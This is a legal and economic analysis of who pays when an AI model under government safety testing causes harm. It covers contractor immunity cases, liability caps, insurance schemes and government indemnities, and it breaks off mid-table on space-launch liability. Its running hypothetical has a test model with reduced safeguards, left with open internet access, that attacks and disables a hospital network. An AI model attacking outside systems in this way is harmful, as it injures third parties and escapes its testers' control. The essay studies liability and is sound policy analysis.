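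One defence for government contractors comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the dikes, as expected, caused the river to wash away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company owed nothing, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority.

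Contractors had often treated *Yearsley* as a share in the government's own immunity. The Court rejected that view in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026, available at FindLaw). Immigration detainees had sued a private detention company that made them clean common areas without pay and offered them $1 a day for other work. The company claimed a right not to stand trial. The justices held that *Yearsley* provides only a defence on the merits, so the contractor must show that it acted lawfully under a valid authorisation. If the trial judge rejects the defence, the contractor cannot appeal until the case is over.

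The ruling helps the hospital group considerably in practice, because the contractor may hold the server records that reveal what went wrong, and it can no longer hope to halt the case for a year or two with an early appeal. The ruling also strengthens the group's legal argument. In *Yearsley*, the government had a legal right to alter the river and passed it on to the company, but no institute has a right to disable a hospital. The contractor would reply that the institute authorised an open internet connection, not the attack, and that opening the connection was lawful. A court would have to decide whether the lawsuit was about the connection or the attack.

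The other defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned because, his father claimed, the escape hatch of his helicopter opened outward. The military's contract required a hatch of that kind. The Court held that a state-law claim over the design of military equipment fails on three conditions:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
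- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

A supplier that sells the government an off-the-shelf product usually gets no protection. A company also usually gets none if its contract specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its design, because the company can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

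In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided in April 2026, a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend these defences. A Taliban operative working for a military contractor had blown himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found that the contractor had failed to supervise him as its contract required, and had let him check out tools that he did not need for his job and used to make the bomb. A wounded soldier sued for negligence. The lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from wartime operations under military command, but the majority revived it. In its view, *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the claimant complains of, so a contractor that allegedly broke its instructions cannot rely on it.

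The three dissenters would have protected the contractor, but their reasoning relied on the federal government's exclusive power to wage war and would be hard to extend to an AI test on rented servers in Virginia.

After *Hencely*, the contractor's position depends on what the institute told it to do. It has a good defence to a claim about an open internet connection if the institute ordered it to leave the connection open, but none if the institute told it to close the connection and an engineer misconfigured the firewall. A brief that asked only for "a secure test environment" would resemble the contract for the air conditioner, and the contractor would be responsible for how it built that environment. The majority also pointed out that Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for those carrying out atomic weapons tests. Executive Order 14409 gives AI contractors no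 comparable protection.

### When a developer counts as a contractor

The developer would like to use these defences too, because it reduced the safeguards at the institute's request. It would first have to show that it was doing the government's work. A developer that accepts an invitation to have its product examined before release is closer to a carmaker that lends a new car for a crash test, and has little in common with a company that builds dikes on government orders.

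The developer's agreement with the government may further weaken its position. The Court in *Menocal* explained *Yearsley* in terms of agency, the law of acting on another's behalf. In the standard research agreement of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parties declare that they are independent and not each other's agents, and each keeps sole control of its own staff and operations. A developer that signed such a term would struggle to argue later that it had acted as the government's agent.

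The developer's case would be much stronger if the government had paid it to build a special version of the model to detailed written requirements. Even then, the outcome would depend on the hospital group's complaint. If the complaint is that the developer removed a particular filter, and the institute specified that removal, the developer resembles the helicopter maker in *Boyle*. If the complaint is that the model tended to attack outside systems, the developer's position is weaker, because that tendency came with its stock product and the institute never asked for it. A developer that knew of the tendency and didn't disclose it would fail *Boyle*'s warning condition anyway. Appeals courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* applies beyond military equipment.

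The same question arises for organisations that help with testing. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed a set of 600 chemistry questions with the American centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the work came out of a research partnership announced in February 2025. Such a partner may have no government instructions to cite in its defence. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, however, the Department of Energy (2024) arranged for national laboratory staff to work on AI with NIST at the Energy Department's direction and under the laboratories' existing operating contracts. A laboratory operator that carried out a test on those terms could invoke *Yearsley* much more convincingly than a developer could.

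### Who promises to cover whom

An agreement between a testing body and a developer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the hospital group's claim, because the group never signed it.

NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the template for its joint research with companies, requires the company to indemnify the government and gives the company no indemnity in return. The company's indemnity covers losses to its own project team, unless gross negligence or wrongful acts by NIST caused them. It also covers losses that arise when the company uses NIST's research. If NIST damages equipment the company has lent it, the company bears the loss. The government pays tort claims over the work only to the extent the Federal Tort Claims Act requires.

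These promises would do little in the hospital case. The hospital's staff are not on the developer's project team, and the damage came from the institute's own test, not the developer's use of NIST research. If the hospital group won against both the institute and the developer, each would bear its own liability under the template.

NIST used broader wording for its AI consortium, a group of companies and researchers that works with it on measuring AI systems. The original members agreed to cover losses "to or by" their project teams. If a developer's engineer injured an outsider by mistake, the developer might therefore have to reimburse the government. The clause probably wouldn't cover an attack by the model itself, since NIST's general template defines a project team as personnel. The clause may also be out of date, because original members received draft amendments to their agreements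 in 2026, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The consortium does not evaluate commercial products in any case, according to the same FAQs.

Only the developer promises indemnity, because a government official cannot promise it in return unless a statute allows it. Research agreements in Law Insider's contract collection include a standard statement that the government has no statutory authority to indemnify the collaborator.

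The terms of the agreements for testing frontier models are not public. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the American centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but the public cannot tell whether the new versions deal with injured third parties. They may not follow the NIST template, because a leading developer that can refuse to hand over its model has far more bargaining power than an ordinary consortium member and may have insisted on better terms.

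### Suing the British government

A British hospital group would have an easier route to court. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the government for the torts of its servants and agents much as they would sue a private employer. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the group would sue the department.

The British Act has no general exception for discretionary decisions. English judges are still reluctant to review choices about policy or the use of scarce resources, and they consider this when deciding whether the government owed a duty of care and whether it broke that duty. Public bodies generally owe the same duty as anyone else not to injure people through their own actions, such as running an agent on the open internet. The UK Supreme Court explained this duty in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), when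 it held the police liable after officers arresting a suspected drug dealer knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by.

After an incident like AISI's in July 2026, an American court would probably treat the deliberate decision to leave internet access on as a protected policy choice. An English court could consider whether the decision was reasonable, and AISI's published admissions would help the claimant. But AISI identified no harm, and a negligence claim requires damage.

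English law limits compensation for financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on the batches it could not melt during the power cut. Under that decision, a hospital group that had to cancel operations during a network outage would have trouble recovering its financial losses. Strict liability is unlikely to help either, because the English rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), applies to dangerous things that escape from a person's land, and a software agent does not fit that description well.

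The law leaves a further gap when an AI agent harms someone in another country, as it easily can over the internet. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad, and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court held that a claim arises where the injury occurs. A hospital in Toronto therefore could not sue under the Act, even if an American tester had made every mistake in Maryland. An American hospital that sued the British government in an American court would probably fail too, and would then have to sue in Britain. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed the claim of a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

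### Where the hospital group stands

Immunity for one party can reduce what the hospital group recovers, even when it has a good claim against the others. Suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the federal institute, 25 per cent on the developer and 15 per cent on the contractor. If the discretionary function exception protects the institute, and state law limits each remaining defendant to its own share, the hospital group can collect at most $160 million of its $400 million loss.

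It could also recover nothing, without anyone having broken a rule, if the institute decided as a matter of policy to leave the connection open, the contractor opened it exactly as ordered, and the developer took reasonable care and warned the institute of every danger it knew about.

| Party | Ground for suing | Main defence | When the hospital group may get nothing from this party |
|---|---|---|---|
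| Federal institute | Staff carelessness, under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Discretionary function exception | The harm came from a policy choice, nobody can prove carelessness, or the hospital is abroad |
| Contractor | Negligence, and possibly strict liability | *Yearsley*, if it followed valid instructions | It did exactly what the institute ordered |
| Developer | Negligence in reducing safeguards, handing over the model or failing to warn; possibly strict liability | Reasonable care; *Boyle* or *Yearsley* only if it counts as a contractor | It took reasonable care and the court rejects strict liability |
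| British institute, if it ran the test instead | Staff carelessness, under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 | No duty of care, or reasonable conduct | The loss is purely financial, or the staff took reasonable care |

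## What does a cap on liability do to a developer's precautions?

The developer does not have to worry about losing any part of the $400 million that the hospital group cannot collect from it. A developer that expects to pay less for accidents may spend less on preventing them. How much less depends on the size of the cap, the liability rule, and whether an insurer or anyone else has a reason to insist on precautions.

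### The arithmetic of a precaution

The economic model of accident law, much of it developed by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, starts from the assumption that a firm takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids.

Suppose that, before handing over its model, the developer in the hospital case could spend $2 million studying how the model behaves without its safeguards and fixing the worst of what it finds. This would cut the chance of the $400 million outage from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the expected loss from $4 million to $0.8 million. The saving of $3.2 million exceeds the cost, so the precaution is worth taking, and under Learned Hand's formula it would be careless to leave it out.

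Under strict liability without a cap, the developer bears the whole expected loss and takes the precaution. Now let the law cap its liability at an amount K that is below $400 million. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay 1 per cent of K. With it, the developer spends $2 million and still expects to pay 0.2 per cent of K. It takes the precaution only if

$2 million + 0.002K < 0.01K

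which means that K must be more than $250 million.

Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has met its duty of care and owes nothing, even if the outage happens anyway. The precaution costs $2 million and going without it costs 1 per cent of K, so the developer takes it if K is more than $200 million. This threshold is lower than the one under strict liability because there a careful developer still pays if the outage happens.

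| Cap | Expected cost without the precaution, either rule | With it, strict liability | With it, negligence | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2.2 million | $2 million | No |
| $225 million | $2.25 million | $2.45 million | $2 million | Only under negligence |
| $300 million | $3 million | $2.6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| No cap | $4 million | $2.8 million | $2 million | Yes |

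A developer still has reason to take some precautions under a low cap. With a cap of $100 million, a strictly liable developer would pay up to $800,000 for the same reduction in risk, and would forgo precautions that cost more than that.

The negligence threshold also depends on courts always recognising carelessness. If the hospital group could prove carelessness only half the time, the developer's expected liability would halve and the threshold would double to $400 million, the entire loss. Even an uncapped developer would then gain nothing by taking the precaution. A strict causation requirement would also raise the threshold. If courts could identify the accidents that the precaution would have prevented, and made the careless developer pay only for those, the threshold under negligence would be $250 million, the same as under strict liability.

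Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to find out who caused the damage. If they traced only half of such attacks to their source, a precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if damages exceeded $500 million, but the whole loss is $400 million. Leaving a test unpublished can make attacks harder to trace, and so can weaken precautions as much as a cap can. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat victims who do not sue and injurers who cannot pay as separate problems, and dispute the usual view that negligence handles both better than strict liability does.

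### When the developer could not pay anyway

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what a court finds it owes. Such a party behaves as if its liability were capped at the value of its assets. A developer with $100 million in assets loses $100 million whether the court awards the hospital group $100 million or $400 million, so it skips the $2 million precaution, just as a developer with a legal cap of $100 million would.

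Shavell (2005) shows that potentially judgment-proof parties, whose assets may not cover the harm they cause, engage in harmful activities too often as well as too carelessly. In the example, a developer with $100 million at stake expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it would go ahead with a test worth $1.5 million to it, even though the test would cost society at least $2.8 million in precautions and expected harm.

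Too few developers may take part in government tests, because they may earn nothing from them. A cap on liability would make taking part more attractive, but it would also weaken developers' incentive to take precautions. The government could instead pay developers for their time, which would not weaken that incentive.

The model does not settle whether negligence or strict liability works better on poor firms. Shavell's analysis, which treats care as effort, favors negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse when care costs money: a judgment-proof party then takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Part of the reason is that victims cannot later collect money already spent on care. In the hospital example, this lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $250 million in assets to $249.5 million.

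The leading developers could probably pay for the hospital's outage. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the think tank CSIS. A legal cap of $100 million would weaken such a developer's incentive to take precautions, but it would not affect a contractor with $20 million in assets, which could lose no more than that anyway. For far larger disasters, every developer is judgment-proof. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses the example of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, a loss that no AI firm is likely to be able to cover alone.

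Firms also have reasons besides liability to take care, such as keeping their customers. But the hospital group is not a customer, so it cannot take its business elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure does much less to prevent catastrophic accidents of this kind than to prevent accidents involving a firm's own products.

### What an insurance premium would change

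Compulsory insurance can restore the missing incentive if the insurer charges according to risk. Suppose the law requires the developer with $100 million in assets, under strict liability, to insure for the full $400 million. An insurer that charged exactly its expected payout would charge $4 million without the precaution and $0.8 million with it. The developer would save $3.2 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the precaution, so it would take it, even though it could not have paid the hospital group in full itself.

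If the law also capped liability at $100 million, the developer would need only $100 million of insurance. Taking the precaution would then cut the premium from $1 million to $200,000, and the $800,000 saved would not pay for the precaution. Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of money, but not for a legal cap that is too low. For the precaution to pay for itself under strict liability, the cover must exceed $250 million, the same threshold as for a cap.

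The insurer must also be able to tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges careful and careless developers the same, and a developer saves nothing by being careful. This moral hazard can leave the public worse off than if the developer had no insurance. A developer rich enough to pay $400 million would take the precaution if it were uninsured, but might drop it after buying full cover at a flat price. The insurer's price can be imprecise as long as it passes on at least $2 million of the $3.2 million saving.

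Besides setting the premium, insurers can make the developer pay the first part of each loss, inspect its work, refuse to insure it without certain precautions, and decline to pay if it breaks the policy's terms. In Trout's account, insurance reduces harm overall when these measures outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. An insurer would find this hard to achieve in a classified test, where it might not be allowed to see the network or the instructions.

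### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The main American precedent for combining a cap with compulsory insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident at a price electricity companies could afford, and the companies did not want to build reactors without insurance. Congress made operators buy the $60 million of insurance then available, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million.

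In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer with a pool funded by the operators. Each large reactor must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, including those whose reactors were not involved. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put this pool at about $13 billion. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, which comes to about $15 billion across roughly 95 reactors.

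Above the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and do what it finds necessary to compensate the public, but doesn't guarantee any particular sum. This is a weaker commitment than the third layer of government cover that Trout and colleagues describe. Other countries use government money more directly. Under the Paris Convention, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million from several states together.

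The American system also simplifies claims. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators must give up their main defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The operator's cover extends to other companies that may be liable, such as the reactor's designer.

The Act's effect on safety is harder to judge. If one reactor caused $10 billion of damage, the pool would cover about $9.5 billion, or roughly $100 million per reactor. The operator responsible would pay the same for its reactor as everyone else, about 1 per cent of the loss. The fees for the government's original promise did not reward care either. Trout (2024), whose *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a government indemnity with risk-based fees, points out that the nuclear fees depended on a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running its plant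 more safely.

Other pressures partly made up for this. A serious accident destroys the operator's plant, and the regulator can withdraw its licence. Insurers send engineers to inspect reactors. Because the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, the operators also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how the institute once got a utility's senior executives dismissed by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings those executives had ignored.

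AI developers have no licence to lose comparable to a nuclear operator's. If Congress gave them the nuclear industry's liability cap without its inspectors and regulator, the cap would weaken their precautions.

### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

A cap also saves operators the cost of insuring against larger losses. In a 1990 article, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this saving for nuclear reactors. They inferred how likely insurers thought larger losses were from the price of the limited cover insurers sold, then used this to price the missing cover above the cap. Their estimate was about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules in force after 1988. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected a mathematical error in the calculation, which reduced the figure to a little over $2 million.

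The corrected number deserves more trust than the original, but not much. Insurers' prices for ordinary losses are weak evidence about accidents that have never happened, and the result depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate from one to the other. Both estimates measure the cap's monetary value to operators, not how many precautions they dropped because of it. A cap could be worth little to a firm in an average year and still change its decision about an expensive safeguard.

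### The Energy Department's contractors

Companies that run nuclear sites for the Energy Department are covered separately under the same Act, and their position is closer to that of an AI contractor working for a testing body. The department promises to pay for their nuclear accidents, up to an amount that Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and that is adjusted for inflation. The contractors do not normally have to buy insurance first or join the operators' pool, and the promise holds even if they were grossly negligent.

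In the model, liability gives a contractor with free and complete cover no financial reason to take the $2 million precaution. Congress recognised the problem in 1988 and allowed the department to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. A fine can restore the incentive if it is large enough and likely enough. If inspectors were certain to notice that the precaution was missing, a fine of just over $2 million would be enough, however large the possible disaster.

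### A cap that follows the insurance market

Congress took another approach in the SAFETY Act of 2002, passed after the September 11 attacks because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed to stop an attack. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as a qualified anti-terrorism technology. It then decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount becomes the seller's cap for claims arising from an act of terrorism. The department cannot require more insurance than the world market reasonably offers, or so much that it would unreasonably distort the product's price.

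A seller can go further and apply for certification. Certification creates a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence from *Boyle*, which a claimant can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

The Act covers products under development. The department can give a developmental testing and evaluation designation to a promising technology that still needs trials. The designation normally lasts no more than three years, and the department can restrict where the seller uses the technology and end the protection early. A legislature writing rules for AI tests could use these terms almost unchanged, because they limit the protection to a defined trial and let an official end it.

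The Act would not help the developer in the hospital case, since an accident during an AI test is not an act of terrorism. CSIS suggests a similar federal qualification scheme for AI. Tying the cap to insurance ensures that there is always money to pay the remaining liability. But the cap also falls when insurers become nervous and offer less cover, so developers would get the most protection when insurers understood the danger least. If the developer could buy $300 million of cover, the cap would be $300 million and it would take the $2 million precaution. If insurers offered only $50 million, it would spend no more than $400,000 on the same reduction in risk under strict liability.

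### Strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI

Trout's proposal follows the nuclear model most closely. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. It would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable to the victims.

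He defends the cap on the ground that a developer's assets already limit its liability. If the law sets the cap well above what the developer owns and makes it insure up to the cap, the developer faces more liability than before. This is right for a cap set that high, but it would not hold for a $100 million cap on a developer that could pay $400 million. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful. In the hospital case, damages would never reach a cap of that size, so the developer's incentive to take precautions would come from the risk-priced insurance premium.

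Trout also argues that insurance should be compulsory because optimistic developers move faster, so the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay for the risk every year, even if they don't believe the loss will happen.

Making only the developer liable is a poor fit for government tests. Trout relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than operators can, particularly when a model acts autonomously. In a government-run test, though, the institute may have opened the network connection and the contractor may have misconfigured the firewall. If neither can be held liable to the hospital group, both have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues note that under a typical exclusive regime the developer could still try to recover from them afterwards. But the developer's claim against a federal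 institute would face the same immunity that blocked the hospital group.

In his later article, Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks, preferably met through a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned entirely by the one company they cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, according to CSIS. A developer that pays premiums to its own subsidiary is still relying on its own money unless the subsidiary passes the risk on to an outside insurer. The other companies in a mutual have a reason to ask about a developer's precautions.

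### Making competitors pay the excess

Friedman would create that reason without requiring insurance. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He models the scheme on the state funds through which American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor.

Suppose the developer has $100 million and its competitors must pay the remaining $300 million. The developer's calculation does not change, so it still skips the $2 million precaution. But the precaution would cut its competitors' expected payment from $3 million to $600,000, a saving of $2.4 million. They would therefore gain by making the developer take the precaution, even if they had to pay for it themselves.

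But developers would have to act together. If four competitors have equal shares, each saves $600,000, and none would spend $2 million alone. Friedman expects developers to reach safety agreements with one another and would exempt these from antitrust law if necessary. Such agreements are plausible for published safety standards, but much less so for a classified test of an unreleased model, which a developer would hardly want its rivals to inspect.

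The formula for sharing the cost has a similar problem to the nuclear fees. Friedman wants each firm's share to reflect how risky the firm is, and suggests estimating this from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. None of these would fall if a developer studied its model carefully before a test, so the formula would encourage developers to be smaller rather than more careful.

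Friedman's safeguard against moral hazard is to make competitors pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He also considers making them pay sooner, because bankruptcy could remove a developer doing valuable safety work or transfer its technology to someone worse. But if competitors covered all losses above $100 million, a rich developer would have the same incentive to take precautions as under a $100 million cap. Treating the competitors' payments as loans to the responsible developer, as Friedman suggests, would solve most of that problem.

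### A federal layer on top

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but introduce it in stages, after collecting data on incidents. Developers and insurers would bear the first losses, the industry would bear the next layer, and the government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS prefers this to the federal programme for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy, citing evidence that it has created moral hazard.

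The order of the layers is sensible. If the first layer were as large as the nuclear one, private insurance would cover the hospital's entire $400 million, and the insurer could still charge the developer a lower premium for taking the precaution. The federal layer would matter only for much larger disasters.

A government backstop affects a developer's precautions as soon as Congress promises it, even if it never pays out. A developer that knows the government will bear losses above $20 billion has less reason to spend money on preventing a $100 billion disaster. The study therefore goes too far when it says that a backstop which never pays out would cost nothing. Charging the developer for the backstop according to its risk would help, but that risk may be impossible to estimate.

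Congress would also have to define the event that triggers payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". CSIS adds that the comparison with nuclear power is strained, because about a hundred commercial reactors operate in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have connected AI models to millions of processes. This objection is much weaker for government tests, because a testing body knows which model it is running, on which computers and when. A law could therefore cover harm from a registered test without defining AI incidents in general.

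### Will anyone sell the insurance?

Any scheme based on insurance needs insurers willing to sell the coverage, and most are currently pulling back from AI risks. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. More than 60 insurance groups filed for such exclusions in 2026. In July, the company that drafts much of the industry's standard wording confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

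The remaining cover is small compared with the hospital's loss. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would be just enough to make the $2 million precaution worthwhile under strict liability, if the policy covered tests and its premium reflected whether the developer took the precaution.

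Insurers have good reasons for caution. They usually set prices from long records of similar losses, but no such record exists for agents that attack hospitals. They also spread risk over customers who rarely suffer losses at the same time, but thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. And they cannot see how their customers use AI. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of insurability and had significant difficulty with five more.

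CSIS reports that the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider such worries exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to develop, as it did for cyber attacks. But the cyber market took about 20 years to develop, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued that cyber insurers competed on price without doing much to improve their customers' security. A similar market for AI would weaken developers' precautions, because insurance makes carelessness worse when cover is cheap and sold at a flat price.

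Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share incident data and base prices on tests of the AI systems instead of waiting for years of claims. Their report has contributors from large insurers and AI developers, but its lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry see warnings about unpriced AI risk as part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

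Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund and earn high interest, but would lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster occurred. Developers with poor safety ratings would pay more. The paper estimates that five leading developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. One outage like the hospital group's would use up most or all of that.

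The bonds would also be expensive. The estimate assumes a 2 per cent annual chance of losing the money and a price of 10 to 14 per cent, so developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. This margin reflects how little investors know, and it would discourage voluntary purchases. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) similarly expects a public backstop to become plausible only after enough incidents have occurred to define a trigger and show that simultaneous losses are a real danger.

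Government testing could fill part of this gap. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, which no private evaluator could produce. These scores would help an insurer judge what a model can do, but to price the hospital's risk, the insurer would also need to know whether the institute's staff had left the network connection open.

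## When should the government agree to pay in the developer's place?

Insurers sell little cover for AI agents, so a developer might ask the government for an indemnity before it lends a testing body a model with reduced safeguards. The hospital group would keep its full claim and might be better off than without the indemnity. A contractor with $20 million in assets cannot pay a $400 million judgment, but if the government has agreed to indemnify the contractor, the group can collect the rest from the government.

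An indemnity covers only what the developer owes. Under a negligence rule, taxpayers pay only if the developer settles or a court finds it careless, and the victims of an accident that was nobody's fault get nothing. An indemnity makes more sense alongside strict liability, and the American nuclear scheme in effect combines the two for serious accidents.

### Why officials cannot simply promise to pay

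The Antideficiency Act prohibits federal officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. A promise to cover whatever a developer may owe commits an unknown sum, so officials can make one only if a statute allows it. An official who makes such a promise without that authority risks dismissal or, if the violation is deliberate, prosecution.

A developer cannot assume that the government will reimburse it for doing what officials asked. The companies in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996) had made Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, to the military's specifications. They contributed to a $180 million settlement with veterans and asked the government to pay them back. The Supreme Court found no implied promise of reimbursement in their contracts, partly because the Antideficiency Act would normally have barred officials from making one. A developer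 that removes safeguards at an institute's request would face the same difficulty unless it first obtained a written indemnity authorized by statute.

### Public Law 85-804

The broadest statute of this kind is Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958. It lets the President authorise departments with defence functions to make contracts on terms that other laws would forbid, when doing so would help national defence. The current rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*. They cover both the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre.

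Only the head of the department can approve an indemnity against an "unusually hazardous" risk, whatever the amount. The contractor describes the risk and lists its insurance. The official handling the contract must then submit, among other things:

- a definition of the risk that both sides accept;
- a statement that the indemnity would help national defence;
- a statement that the risk could create liability beyond the financial protection reasonably available;
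- a statement that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements.

A developer could easily meet the condition about financial protection, since specialist AI insurance policies pay at most $50 million. The practices that US agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary, so the safety condition would mean little for AI unless the institute wrote its own binding rules. Defining the risk would take more thought. A clause about model theft would not cover an agent that attacked a hospital, and a clause about "AI incidents" would lead to a dispute over what it covered.

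When a department uses this law for anything other than these indemnities, it must stay within its appropriation, and it must notify Congress and wait before committing more than $150 million. The Federal Acquisition Regulation exempts the indemnities from both rules. A cabinet secretary could therefore promise to cover a $10 billion disaster without a vote in Congress. The regulation still forbids using the law in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity", or when the department has another adequate power.

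The department can require the contractor to carry insurance. According to SamSearch, a website about government contracts, the standard clause excludes losses within the contractor's insurance deductible, and the government does not pay more if the contractor later reduces its cover. *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804*, a summary of the same clause, lists wilful misconduct and lack of good faith among the exclusions. That exclusion applies only to damage to the contractor's own property and to claims by the government, so the indemnity still covers an outsider's claim even when the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith. This helps the hospital group, but it removes much of the contractor's financial incentive to act responsibly.

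The law also works through contracts. An informal arrangement in which a developer lends its model for free might not count as one, so an institute that wanted to use the law would be wise to sign a proper contract first.

### Research contracts for the armed forces

The Army, Navy and Air Force have a narrower power under 10 U.S.C. 3861, *Research and development contracts*. If the Secretary of the service approves, a research or development contract can promise that the government will cover outsiders' claims for death, injury or property damage. The harm must arise directly from the work, and the government pays only what insurance does not. Under the Defense Department's purchasing rules, in DFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, officials are to define the specific hazardous risks clearly in the contract. The Army's version, AFARS, also calls for an explanation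 of why the indemnity would serve the government's interest.

The statute requires payments to come from money already available for the contract or for research, or from a new appropriation, so Congress might have to vote before the developer received $300 million.

This research power fits neither of the American testing channels, because the Commerce Department is civilian and the NSA is part of the Defense Department but not of a military service. It could cover an Air Force contract to test how well a model attacks networks. If that contract also included other work, DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* would allow indemnification under Public Law 85-804 only for the part the research power could not cover.

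Either indemnity might also fail to cover much of the hospital's loss. The research provision covers loss of or damage to property. The standard clause under Public Law 85-804 adds loss of use, which better describes a disabled network, but the developer would still have to argue that loss of use includes revenue lost from cancelled operations. A developer with an indemnity could therefore still have to pay a large part of the judgment.

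Neither law mentions or excludes AI. Departments have used Public Law 85-804 for nuclear work and, in 1998, for the maker of the military's anthrax vaccine. It is unclear whether any department has used either law to cover an AI test, because the agreements for testing frontier models are private and a department can put the details of an indemnity in a classified document.

### How the government shares the risk of a rocket launch

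The liability scheme for commercial space launches is already in use and involves less discretion. Congress created it in 1988, partly because treaties make the United States liable when its launches damage another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). It has three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Main condition |
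|---|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | The launch company's insurer | The maximum probable loss, up to $500 million for outsiders' claims | The company must have it before launch |
| Government payment | Taxpayers | Up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, in 1989 dollars | Congress must provide the money |
| Remainder | The launch company | Whatever it still owes | None, and federal law requires no insurance |

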